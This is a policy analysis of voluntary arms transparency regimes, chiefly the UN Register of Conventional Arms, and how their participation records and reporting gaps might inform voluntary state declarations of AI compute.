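# Voluntary arms transparency regimes as precedents for declaring state AI compute

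## Arms transparency and the question of declaring state AI compute

Arms transparency is governments' practice of telling each other, or the public, about their armed forces and weapons. The best known transparency regime, or standing arrangement for doing this, is the UN Register of Conventional Arms ("the Register"), through which governments report their arms imports and exports each year. In Europe and North America, governments have also exchanged data on their forces under the Vienna Document and photographed each other's territory from the air under the Open Skies Treaty. Many governments now own chips and data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). These also have military value, and governments could in principle declare them too. It is uncertain which governments would do so voluntarily if invited, and how fully, but the arms regimes offer more than thirty years of evidence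 on how states respond to similar requests.

### What state AI compute is

Developers train AI systems on specialised chips, and the finished systems run on similar chips. Data centres link thousands of these chips and supply electricity and cooling. AI compute means the chips and the data centres together. State AI compute, also called sovereign AI compute, is the part that a government owns, controls or funds for its own use, for civilian or military work. Counting it is harder than counting tanks because chips differ greatly in performance and governments often rent them.

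Governments want their own AI compute for both civilian and military reasons. The civilian reasons include supporting university research, running public services that handle citizens' records, and depending less on foreign suppliers. On the military side, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that large language models can take on for armed forces, including summarising intelligence, selecting targets, automating cyber operations and, at the extreme, nuclear command and control. A defence ministry that feeds secret data into such a model has an obvious reason to run it on machines the ministry controls.

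A government that rents compute abroad may also have its access cut off by another government, a risk that owning compute reduces. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

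A reporting rule that covered only companies would miss much of the compute that states hold. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to report its large clusters of chips to a regulator. The law would cover a firm that trains a commercial model, but not an intelligence agency that buys the same chips and installs them on its own site. Legislators often exempt defence and intelligence bodies from technology rules in any case. Even if the seller has to report the sale, the report gives little information about where the chips go afterwards or how they are used. As Shoker and colleagues point out, private laboratories develop most frontier AI, so even a complete set of state declarations would leave out a large part of the world's compute. An outsider would need both company reports and state declarations for a full account.

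Compute also has more varied uses than weapons, which limits what any declaration can reveal. A battle tank has one purpose, so a rival who knows how many a state owns knows something about what that state can do with them. A cluster of chips can model the climate one week and sort drone footage the next. Shoker and colleagues make this point about AI in general, writing that possession of the technology does not predict how a state intends to use it. A count of chips therefore gives an upper limit on what a government could do with its own hardware, but does not show what the hardware is for.

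### What transparency is for

A declaration is a state's own statement of what it holds, buys, sells or plans. Verification means checking that statement through inspections, overflights, sensors or independent data. A state can make a declaration without letting anyone check it, and others can monitor a state by satellite even if it declares nothing.

Both are usually classed as confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce fear and miscalculation between states without limiting their weapons. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the modern form to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and agreed in 1972 to notify each other of naval exercises. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, under which they exchanged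 information about major military activities and invited observers on a voluntary basis. The Stockholm Document added provisions for verification only in 1986, eleven years later, and the first Vienna Document added annual exchanges of military information in 1990. This history gives some support for starting with unverified declarations of compute, although the later steps came as the Cold War was ending, and states can't count on a similar easing of tensions.

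The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, says that transparency reduces ambiguity and tension and can encourage restraint in the production and transfer of arms. The data can also give diplomats early warning, with time to act, and supplement the figures that research institutes gather. UNODA presents these as aims, and whether the regimes achieve them depends heavily on who reports.

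Without a declaration, a government has to infer how much AI compute a rival owns from limited evidence, and a cautious planner will tend to assume the worst. In November 2026, for example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried to explain why Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip that Nvidia may sell them under licence. He put this down to China's effort to build its own chips and guessed that China was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He may be right, but few orders could also mean that China has a better domestic supply than Washington believes, or that it obtains chips by other routes. A credible Chinese declaration would narrow the range of plausible estimates.

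Early warning requires declarations over several years, because a single year's figure can't show a build-up. It also requires prompt reporting. Reports to the Register are due on 31 May and cover the previous calendar year. If governments declared compute on that timetable, other countries might not learn of chips delivered in early January until almost seventeen months later, which is a long time in AI. Declaring planned data centres would give more warning than declaring installed chips, but governments would probably be more reluctant to do it.

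Even an unverified declaration gives other states a figure to compare with other evidence. If a government declared 40,000 AI chips, and satellite images then showed a state-owned site with cooling and power equipment for five times as many, other governments could ask about the discrepancy. The government might have an innocent explanation, such as a half-empty hall or a commercial tenant, but it would have to give one. Some governments may prefer not to declare anything, partly because a false declaration could be exposed.

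Regular reporting can also reassure rivals, largely regardless of what the reports contain. Shoker and colleagues observe that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, through a data exchange that dates from the Cold War. American officials could point to this as a sign of restraint at a time of nuclear alarm. For the same reason, a sudden stop is alarming. If a government reports for ten years and then misses a year, its rivals will suspect a motive, even if the real cause is a vacant post in the ministry.

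### What "voluntary" can mean

People use "voluntary" for three arrangements with different legal force. In the loosest, an international body invites states to report information, and a state that ignores the request breaks no promise. Under a politically binding commitment, governments have promised to provide the information, so others can fairly complain of a breach, but no one can enforce the promise as treaty law. A treaty with an exit clause legally binds a state until it withdraws by giving notice.

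The three regimes differ in how strongly they bind states. Reporting to the Register is voluntary, and UNODA says member states "are requested" to report. The Vienna Document is politically binding and commits the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to give each other data on their forces every year. The Open Skies Treaty legally binds its parties to accept unarmed observation flights over their territory, though any party may withdraw.

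Because of these differences, gaps in the three records are not all the same kind of failure. A state that sends nothing to the Register has declined a request, perhaps out of hostility or perhaps because no official had time. Withholding Vienna Document data breaks a commitment, while a state that leaves Open Skies is using a right the treaty gives it.

An invitation to declare state AI compute would, at least at first, be voluntary, like the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Register mainly requests data on transfers, meaning weapons that cross a border. UNODA describes data on what a state already holds, or buys from its own factories, as additional background information that governments "may also provide". A declaration of compute would mostly cover holdings, so its closest precedent is this optional part of the Register. The Register's headline participation figures will therefore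 overstate how many states are likely to declare their compute.

Voluntary confidence-building measures are weak but attainable. Shoker and colleagues explain that they require little trust at the outset and, in the United States, need no approval from Congress. They add that a state can revoke such measures to protest against a competitor's behaviour. Being able to leave easily makes governments more willing to join, but it also makes the measures weaker.

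In the Geneva group of government experts on autonomous weapons, governments have already disagreed about how confidence-building measures should relate to binding rules. Puscas records their positions. The Non-Aligned Movement and a number of other states insisted that such measures must not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan argued that they complement binding rules and get their meaning from them. Türkiye wanted to begin with confidence-building and proceed step by step. The United Kingdom held that a binding instrument could not reduce risk and build confidence by itself, and that states would need confidence-building measures even if they agreed on a treaty. Puscas notes that each state's view of these measures matched its wider position in the talks. Something similar would probably happen with compute. States that oppose binding limits on AI could welcome a voluntary declaration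 as a substitute, which could lead states that want limits to distrust it.

### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The question has become more practical because the two leading AI powers are now discussing AI with each other. China and the United States held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with another exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree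 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article. The difference may reflect only President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Still, states cannot fill in a common form until they agree on what to report under each heading, and confidence-building often begins with work on shared terms. In their first set of confidence-building measures for cyberspace, in 2013, European states undertook to exchange lists of their national terminology.

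The stated agenda covers the behaviour of AI models and the response to accidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found that China's public summary did not list those topics, and that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. The items EconoTimes describes do not include declarations of compute stocks. EconoTimes also reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. His suggestion is the nearest to an opening for such declarations, but a total for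 state compute may be too sensitive, because Washington could use an accurate Chinese figure to judge how well US export controls are working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gave no details about them. The same day, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

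Because a voluntary declaration regulates nothing, it might suit a White House that resists global rules. The choice of negotiators is less promising. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry have been the ones speaking publicly about the AI talks, but the most sensitive state compute presumably belongs to defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which communicate through the separate military track. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

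## The UN Register of Conventional Arms: rules and participation

The Register was a response to the 1991 Gulf War. During the 1980s Iraq bought tanks, aircraft and missiles from many suppliers, and in August 1990 it invaded Kuwait. Each supplier knew what it had sold, but no public body added up the sales, so governments that might have worried about the build-up had no shared figures to cite. On 9 December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L, which set up a public register of arms transfers. Governments sent the first reports in 1993, on transfers made in 1992.

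The Register centres on transfers because the Iraqi case had made governments worry about states importing far more weapons than they needed to defend themselves. A state that makes its own weapons can build up just as fast, but little of that buildup appears in the transfer data. A compute register with the same focus would expose countries that buy their chips abroad and miss those that make them at home.

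### One reporting year

UNODA (2026) started the reporting cycle for 2025 transfers on 18 February 2026, when it wrote to the UN missions of all member states asking for reports by 31 May. The letter cites General Assembly resolution 80/28, "Transparency in armaments", adopted on 1 December 2025.

The resolution contains three requests of different strength. The Assembly "calls upon" all members to report their transfers of major weapons. On small arms it says only that reporting is important for states "in a position to do so". For the optional data on holdings and domestic production, it adds the word "voluntarily". An understaffed ministry can tell from this wording which parts it can omit with the least harm to its reputation.

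The major weapons fall into seven categories:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery systems
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including armed drones with rotors
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Small arms and light weapons, from pistols to portable anti-aircraft missiles, form an eighth group that diplomats call the "plus one".

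Groups of government experts review these categories, recently every three years, and the General Assembly decides whether to adopt their proposals. The Assembly added drones with rotors to the fifth category after the 2022 group suggested it. In resolution 80/28, it adapted the Register's scope again, in line with the recommendations of the 2025 group, which Argentina chaired. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) article by two consultants to the 2022 group, reports that every group since 1994 had considered giving domestic procurement a higher status, but that the only change any of them recommended on it was a reference form for states that choose to report it. A three-year review is tolerable for tanks, which stay in service for decades, but it would be slow for AI chips, since a list of reportable models could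 be out of date before the next group met.

Each government's national point of contact compiles the report, usually from other ministries' records, and submits it through an online tool or by email. To make this easier, UNODA offers the tool in all six official UN languages and a step-by-step guide in three, and runs yearly online workshops with UNIDIR. It also keeps asking governments for the name of their current contact, because a request sent to an official who has changed jobs may well go unanswered.

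UNODA asks governments with no transfers to declare to submit a nil return saying so, because otherwise nobody can tell a country that had no transfers from one that did not report. States that do not intend to import or export major weapons for the next three years can tick a box for a rolling nil return, which remains valid for that period. This saves work for small states, but some of the entries for a given year may be based on a declaration made two years earlier.

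UNODA then publishes the reports. Until recently the Secretary-General also compiled them in a yearly document, and the United Nations (2025) edition was 157 pages long. In the 2026 letter, UNODA said it would make submissions public through its online database, and linked this to the UN's wider efficiency drive. States cannot submit reports privately. The Register has no inspectors, and the only routine check is to compare the seller's report of a transfer with the buyer's.

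### How many states report

UNIDIR noted in 2022 that more than 120 states had reported to the Register about twenty years earlier. The UN had about 190 members at the time, so more than 60 per cent took part. The number of reporting states then fell for most of two decades, to a low around report year 2020.

The Register's total for transfers made in 2021 now stands at 65 reports. At the end of August 2022, UNIDIR had counted only 40, from 21 per cent of UN members, and warned that this would be the lowest figure in the Register's thirty-year history if it did not change. That count was incomplete. The deadline had passed only three months earlier, and many governments report late. UNODA also had not yet processed a batch of reports from 18 states, which had agreed that it could reuse reports they had already written for another purpose. UNIDIR's article mentioned both facts.

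The most recent full set of counts comes from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by a policy officer at the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty. The secretariat follows the Register closely because the treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013 to regulate the international arms trade, obliges its parties to report their transfers each year. Nijs adds the reports in the UN's online database to those that UNODA has posted separately on its website, which gives 72 reports (68 plus 4) for report year 2025.

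The table compares his totals with earlier ones. Two of the earlier counts come from *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The earlier figure for 2023 comes from older slides by the ATT Secretariat.

| Report year | Earlier count | Count on 23 August 2026 | Share of the 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 (end of August 2022) | 65 | 34% |
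| 2022 | 77 (5 October 2025) | 79 | 41% |
| 2023 | 69 (older slides) | 72 | 37% |
| 2024 | 68 (5 October 2025) | 76 | 39% |
| 2025 | none | 72 | 37% |

Participation rose sharply after 2020 and has since levelled off at 70-odd states a year. Stohl and Bramlett call the rise between report years 2020 and 2021 significant. The low point was probably around 50, because UNIDIR's warning implies that no earlier year had fallen as low as 40, and the 2020 total must be well below the 65 for 2021. Participation in 2022, the best recent year, was only about two thirds of its level in the early 2000s.

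Late reports keep arriving, so two years can be compared fairly only at the same distance from the deadline. The total for 2024, for example, rose by eight between October 2025 and August 2026. By late August 2026, 72 reports for 2025 were in, whereas UNIDIR had found 40 at almost the same point in the cycle four years earlier. The recovery is large by that measure, although part of it reflects faster handling by UNODA rather than greater willingness among governments to report. If 2025 gains as many late reports as 2024 did, its total will end up slightly above that for 2022.

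UNODA reported in its 2026 letter that 75 states submitted reports in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. These figures count states by the year they submitted a report, even if the report was overdue. They therefore don't contradict the table, but they can't be combined with it in one series.

According to UNODA, 175 states, or nine in ten UN members, have reported to the Register at least once. At least 99 of them did not report for 2024. Most of the states now missing from the Register were therefore once willing and able to report but later stopped. Singapore is one of the exceptions, having told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that it had reported regularly since 1993. High turnout in a first round of AI compute declarations would likewise be weak evidence of turnout in the tenth.

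### The forwarding checkbox

Much of the recovery resulted from a small change to the reporting template for the Arms Trade Treaty. By 2021 many governments had to report the same transfers to both the Register and the treaty, on similar forms with the same deadline, and officials complained of reporting fatigue. That year the treaty's parties adopted a new annual report template with a checkbox that lets a government authorise UNODA to use the relevant contents for the Register. The treaty secretariat then forwards the reports to UNODA in batches, with a formal letter from its head. States could first use the checkbox in 2022, for their reports on 2021.

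Use of the authorisation has grown every year. Stohl and Bramlett found that 29 of the public treaty reports for 2021 (55 per cent) carried it, compared with 36 of 50 (72 per cent) for 2024. States may also keep their treaty reports private, and some that do still give the authorisation. Nijs counted public and private reports together and found that the secretariat had forwarded 31 of 80 for 2021 and 41 of 70 for 2025.

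Those 41 forwarded reports make up at most 57 per cent of the Register's 72 reports for 2025. The treaty's true contribution is smaller, since some of these governments would have reported to UNODA anyway. But the Register has come to depend heavily on the treaty. If the forwarding stopped and none of those states reported separately, about 31 reports would remain, fewer than in the snapshot that alarmed UNIDIR.

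The 2025 expert group also gave the checkbox much of the credit. Its report, document A/80/121, which Stohl and Bramlett quote, found that "a sizeable proportion" of submissions for 2021 to 2023 had come through the treaty secretariat. The group saw the largest effect in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, where few states had reported in the 2010s. That pattern fits the idea that officials there had lacked time rather than willingness, since they resumed reporting once they only had to tick a box. But UNODA also held training workshops in 2023 and 2024, added French and Spanish sessions in 2025, issued new guidance and followed up with governments more actively. Nobody has separated the effect of these efforts from that of the checkbox.

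This method can add few more reports to the Register. By 5 October 2025, only 15 treaty parties had reported to the treaty for 2024 but not to the Register. One of them, the State of Palestine, is a UN observer and does not report to the Register. Another, Malta, had ticked the box and was presumably waiting for its batch to be processed. If all 14 UN members in this group had appeared in the Register, the total at that date would have been 82 instead of 68. Any further increase would have to come from states that report to neither or from states outside the treaty.

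The checkbox worked because governments already had to produce a detailed report by law, and that report only had to be shared with a second recipient. A compute declaration could use the same approach only where governments already compile similar figures for another purpose, such as a public budget or an energy report.

### Who is missing

Counting the states that report gives Palau the same weight as the United States. That is fine for some purposes, since a norm of reporting needs small states too, but it hides that the checkbox led only states already in the Arms Trade Treaty to resume reporting.

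Of the 68 states that had reported to the Register for 2024 by 5 October 2025, 62 were parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. Stohl and Bramlett list the other six as Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. About 80 UN members were not parties to the treaty, and fewer than one in ten of them had reported, compared with just over half of the parties. The United States, Russia and India were among the non-parties that had not reported. France, which is a party, had submitted neither its Register report nor its treaty report, although it has been late before and sent its treaty report for 2023 long after the deadline.

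China had reported its exports of major weapons to the Register but kept its treaty report private. The United States had not filed a public return, although China is usually thought of as the more secretive of the two leading AI powers.

Some of the absent states may have submitted their reports since. Eight reports for 2024 arrived between October 2025 and August 2026, but Nijs gives only totals and doesn't name the countries that sent them.

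Because of these absences, UNODA's estimate that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade does not hold for every year. UNODA bases the figure on "relatively consistent reporting" by the largest exporters, which is reasonable over a long period. UNIDIR found that the 20 largest exporters of 2012 to 2021, which accounted for 98 per cent of the trade, had all published data on their exports through the Register or the treaty. But in October 2025, the reports for 2024 were missing from the United States, France and Russia, the three largest exporters, which together account for more than half of the trade. The exporters' reports for that year therefore could not have covered anywhere near 90 per cent of it.

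Buyers' reports partly make up for sellers' missing ones. If the United States sells aircraft to a country that reports its imports, the sale appears in the Register even if the United States does not report it. This works well for American sales to Europe, where most governments report, but badly for Russian sales. According to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Ukrinform's *Russian arms exports show sharp decline*, 48 per cent of Russian arms exports in 2021 to 2025 went to India, 13 per cent to China and 13 per cent to Belarus. India had not reported for 2024, and China had declared only exports. If the 2024 trade followed the five-year pattern, neither seller nor buyer reported about three fifths of Russia's exports that year.

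For compute, the seller would usually be a company. A chipmaker or cloud provider knows what it has sold to a foreign ministry of defence, but it would not file declarations alongside governments. Unless the exporting state reported its companies' sales, the buying government's compute would go unrecorded if that government did not declare it.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The UN Register is on the list. The US government published the directive in its official gazette, the Federal Register, as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

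It is not obvious what leaving the Register means, because the Register has no members, no notice period for withdrawal, and no agreement that the United States signed and could now renounce. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law permits. For the Register, this presumably means that US officials stop compiling the annual report and stay away from the expert groups. In February 2026, six weeks after the memorandum, UNODA sent its annual letter to the missions of member states as usual. The United States can ignore that letter every year, and a future president could resume participation by answering it.

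Even so, an announced exit is harder to reverse than a missed deadline. When a state simply fails to report, its diplomats can blame a backlog, and lower-level officials can resume reporting without seeking approval. After a presidential order to stop, those officials would first need the order changed. Other governments also can no longer treat the missing report as an oversight.

The memorandum gives no reason specific to the Register. It says that the Secretary of State reviewed US involvement in international organisations under an executive order of February 2025, and that the president then found it "contrary to the interests of the United States" to support the listed ones. The same finding covers the UN climate convention, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Register. In its coverage of the 66 exits, Middle East Eye quoted an argument about "billions of dollars in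 taxpayer money flowing to foreign interests". That argument fits the Register poorly, because reporting to it takes a government little more than some staff time.

The National Association for Gun Rights, a group outside the government, raised a more specific objection in *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*. It welcomed the exit as a blow to global gun control and complained that participating countries must submit detailed import and export reports that cover civilian firearms. Reporting is in fact voluntary, and small arms are an optional addition. There is no evidence that the group's view led to the withdrawal, but its objection shows how an optional addition to a transparency regime can create domestic opposition to the whole regime. A compute declaration that covered commercial data centres could easily do the same.

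The first report due after the memorandum covered 2025 transfers and had a deadline of 31 May 2026. Submitting it would have gone against the president's instruction. It is unclear from Nijs's total of 72 whether the United States submitted one. The memorandum can't explain why the United States missed the previous deadline. By October 2025, three months before Trump signed the memorandum, the US report on 2024 transfers was already four months overdue.

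### Russia's support and its objection

Russia, by contrast, supports the Register in public. On 24 October 2025, its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Register was one of the key mechanisms for transparency and for spotting destabilising accumulations of weapons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). Less than three weeks earlier, Russia had been absent from the list of states that had reported for 2024. Because the regime is voluntary, a government can keep praising it without reporting and face no penalty.

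The delegate added that Russia was sceptical of attempts by "certain countries" to expand the Register's scope. He said states had already used the Register for purposes outside its remit, including to set the terms of arms embargoes. He was probably referring to the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2010, which used the Register's categories to define the banned heavy weapons. Russia voted for both resolutions, which weakens the complaint, but the Council did base prohibitions on seven categories that were written to give states common terms for describing their arms trade.

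Governments negotiating a compute declaration can expect the same suspicion. They would first have to agree on which AI chips count, by performance or by model. A state that faces or fears export controls would see that a rival could easily use that definition in its next set of restrictions. Russia's objection also makes the Register an unpromising place to declare compute. Adding chips would be a far bigger expansion than the changes Russia objected to, and the expert groups that propose such changes normally work by consensus.

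## What states leave out of their Register reports

A government can report to the Register accurately and on time every year and still reveal almost nothing about its arsenal, because it can choose not to report its military holdings (the weapons it already has) or its procurement through national production (the weapons it buys from its own industry).

Suppose two neighbouring states each add 200 new tanks to their armies in the same year. One imports them, so its report shows 200 tanks and the country that sold them. The other orders them from a factory at home. If it neither imported nor exported major weapons that year, it can truthfully submit a nil return, which would count as full participation. The two reports would then show only the first state's build-up.

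### How few states give the optional data

The General Assembly at first presented the optional reporting of holdings and national production as temporary. Its 1991 resolution invited background information "pending the expansion" of the Register's scope, as an expert group recalled in a report published by the United Nations (2016). The Assembly has since widened that scope in other ways, but reporting holdings and national production remains voluntary. The latest resolution, which UNODA quoted in its 2026 letter, calls upon states to provide this information, which is slightly firmer than inviting them to.

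Most governments do not report their holdings or national production to the Register. The best recent count is in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, by Wezeman and Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By the end of 2022 they had found 56 reports covering 2021. All 56 included transfers, 18 included holdings and only 4 included national production. Of the UN's 193 members, 9 per cent therefore reported holdings, the part of the Register closest to a declaration of compute, and 2 per cent reported national production.

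More states used to report national production and holdings. According to the 2016 expert group, an average of 21 states a year gave data on national production in 2008 to 2011, and 10 a year in 2012 to 2015. The group counted 25 states that gave data on holdings in 2013, and 25 again in 2015. The general fall in participation explains only part of the decline, because the share of reports covering each subject also fell. Between 2012 and 2015, 16 to 19 per cent of reports covered national production, compared with 7 per cent of those for 2021. The share covering holdings fell less, from a range of 36 to 46 per cent to 32 per cent.

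The 2022 count is probably a little low. Some governments file late, and the United States included optional data in a report for 2020 that arrived well after the deadline. The Register is otherwise public, but a state may ask for its background information to stay unpublished, according to UNODA's guide for reporting officials, so a count of public reports could miss a few. Neither correction is likely to change the overall result much.

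Wezeman and Wezeman found that China, India and Russia reported their transfers for 2021 but not their holdings or national production. Four other large military powers, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, did provide optional data, though in widely varying detail. The reports for 2021 therefore lack holdings and production data for three countries whose neighbours have strong reasons to watch their arsenals.

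### Why expert groups kept the data optional

The Register requests data on weapons that states import but only invites data on weapons they make. The experts who review the Register have long known that importers can see this as unfair. In 2016 they discussed whether some states were reluctant to take part because the Register is "inherently discriminatory" in this way. They examined a proposal to request both kinds of data on the same basis, but finally recommended that the Secretary-General "continue to invite" data on national production.

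The group's report does not explain why the proposal failed, though it records that some states consider information on their holdings sensitive for their security. The group included officials from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all have large arms industries and would have had the most to disclose. Such groups normally work by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the proposal, but the report does not attribute positions to individual states.

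Other groups have made it easier to volunteer the data without changing its status. In 1997 one recommended that the Secretary-General include it in his annual report. The 2022 group produced a reference form for holdings as well as one for national production, according to the United Nations record of its chair's remarks to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Until then, states had sent the information in many formats, which made it hard to compare. The counts above come from reports for 2021, too early to show whether the forms helped.

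Small arms show how slowly an optional item can gain status. Experts produced a standard form for them in 2006, but no group recommended trying the "seven plus one" formula until 2016. The 2022 group still could not agree to make small arms a full category.

UNIDIR's two consultants to the 2022 group accepted that equal status would answer the complaint about fairness, but doubted that it would do much for participation, because many governments lack the staff and procedures to compile even their transfer data. This is a reasonable argument for leaving things as they are, but it is weaker for national production than for transfers. Most of the governments that struggle to report make no major weapons and could simply enter zero. The extra work would fall mainly on states with an arms industry, which usually have officials who can do it.

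### Weapons built under licence

Under licensed production, a company sells another country the right to build its design, often with components, tooling and training, and a factory in the buying country makes or assembles the finished weapon. No complete tank or aircraft crosses a border, so neither government reports an international transfer. The buying country could list the weapons under national production, but only four states filled in that part of the form for 2021.

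UNIDIR reported in 2022 that many states were turning to arrangements of this kind, and to technology transfer more generally. If the trend continues, the Register could still cover most international transfers but a shrinking share of the weapons that armed forces acquire.

The F-35, an American-designed combat aircraft, shows how production across several countries complicates reporting. Italy need not report an F-35 assembled in Italy for its own air force as an import of a complete aircraft, but it should report one assembled there for the Netherlands as an export, because that aircraft crosses a border. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, Italy delivered five F-35s from its assembly line to the Netherlands in 2021 and left all five out of its report. UNODA's guide suggests noting co-production in the form's remarks column, but this helps only if the state includes the aircraft in its report.

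### Comparing the two ends of a sale

When a seller declares an export of 20 helicopters and the buyer declares an import of the same 20, each report supports the other. The online database shows both sets of figures for comparison. *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library* reproduces a 2022 text in which UNODA called this "a built-in verification mechanism" and added that not all reported transfers match.

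Checking a transfer requires reports from both the exporter and the importer, and for some of the largest flows of weapons there is at most one. Four of the ten largest importers of 2018 to 2022 did not report for 2021: Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan. Saudi Arabia has never reported, and Egypt has done so only once, for 1992. Holdings and national production involve no second state, so if a state understates the number of tanks it owns, no other government's report will contradict it.

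UNODA encourages officials in buying and selling states to contact each other before they file, so that fewer reports conflict by accident. This should remove many honest errors, but it also makes the two states' figures less independent. Two governments that both wanted to keep a sale quiet could use the contact to agree to omit it.

SIPRI's arms transfers database provides a third figure. Its researchers compile it from open sources, so it covers states that never report to the UN. For example, Wezeman and Wezeman identified seven aircraft, four for hunting submarines and three for combat, that the United Kingdom imported in 2021 but left out of its import data. The aircraft came from the United States, which had not yet filed its own report for 2021 because of staffing problems at the State Department. Someone comparing only the two governments' reports would therefore have had no reason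 to suspect that any aircraft were missing.

However, the British government had listed most of the seven aircraft in its optional data on holdings, so the omission was very unlikely to be concealment. Outsiders can use holdings data to check a state's imports even when the seller has not reported.

The American report for 2020 included none of the 50 F-35s that SIPRI estimates the United States delivered to nine states that year. Some foreign-owned F-35s remain at American bases while their pilots train, so officials might not have counted those as exports until the aircraft left the country. That could explain some of the missing F-35s, but hardly all of them.

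### Error and concealment

Many mismatches arise because governments define a transfer differently. UNODA lets each state specify its own criterion, such as when equipment enters or leaves its territory or when ownership changes. Suppose a shipyard hands over a frigate on 20 December and the ship reaches its new home port in January. If the exporter goes by ownership and the importer by arrival, the export appears in the first year's reports and the import in the second's. Both reports are correct under the definitions used. Adding the two years together removes the discrepancy, so this is a useful first test before alleging that a state is hiding something.

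The difference between licences and deliveries is harder to resolve. Some governments keep central records only of the exports they authorise, which may take place years later or never. The 2016 expert group accepted reports based on such records and asked states to label them. The Arms Trade Treaty also permits either kind of figure, since Article 13(3) covers "authorized or actual" exports and imports (reproduced in Stimson Center, 2025). Many governments now let UNODA reuse their treaty reports for the Register, so figures for authorisations can enter it that way too.

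Italy's report for 2021 listed 918 armoured combat vehicles as actually transferred to the Netherlands. Wezeman and Wezeman think this probably refers to a contract for light armoured vehicles with deliveries planned for 2023 to 2026. If so, an accurate Dutch report for 2021 would have shown none of them, and the two reports would have differed by 918 vehicles even though neither country was hiding anything. The same Italian report listed 11,448 armoured combat vehicles for the United States. Wezeman and Wezeman could find no explanation for this number, which does not correspond to anything the United States imported that year or planned to import. Anyone adding up the Register's figures for armoured vehicles in 2021 without checking the individual entries would get a badly inflated total.

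Some entries are also too vague to interpret. The British government reported exporting armoured vehicles to museums, including a replica of a 1940s German Tiger tank, but gave no detailed description of more than 600 missiles. China and Russia gave no model names for 2021. Without model names, readers often cannot tell whether two entries for "combat aircraft" refer to the same delivery, or whether the aircraft are new fighters or old ones from storage.

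Deliberate omissions, by contrast, would tend to involve the same partner or type of weapon missing year after year from a report that was otherwise careful, and perhaps from the partner's report too. Some governments do leave things out on purpose. The 2016 expert group noted that security concerns sometimes led states to submit incomplete returns. It considered this acceptable in a voluntary system, and thought an incomplete report more valuable than none. A government that reports selectively therefore breaks no Register rules and has no duty to mark what it has withheld.

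The omissions that Wezeman and Wezeman describe seem mostly to result from poor record-keeping. F-35 deliveries attract plenty of publicity, and South Korea reported sending a second-hand corvette to Peru but left out a frigate for the Philippines, which it could not have expected to keep secret. But comparing reports with SIPRI's data can only reveal missing transfers that appear in open sources. If both governments omit a transfer and no journalist or analyst has spotted it, the comparison will show no mismatch. The low number of suspicious cases is therefore weak evidence that concealment is rare.

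### What the reports do reveal

Governments sometimes disclose things that outsiders did not know. China's report for 2021 listed exports of armoured vehicles to several African states, with quantities that Wezeman and Wezeman had not found in other open sources. Türkiye likewise gave new details about armoured vehicles it had sent to Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. Both governments published these details even though SIPRI would have had little information with which to detect their omission.

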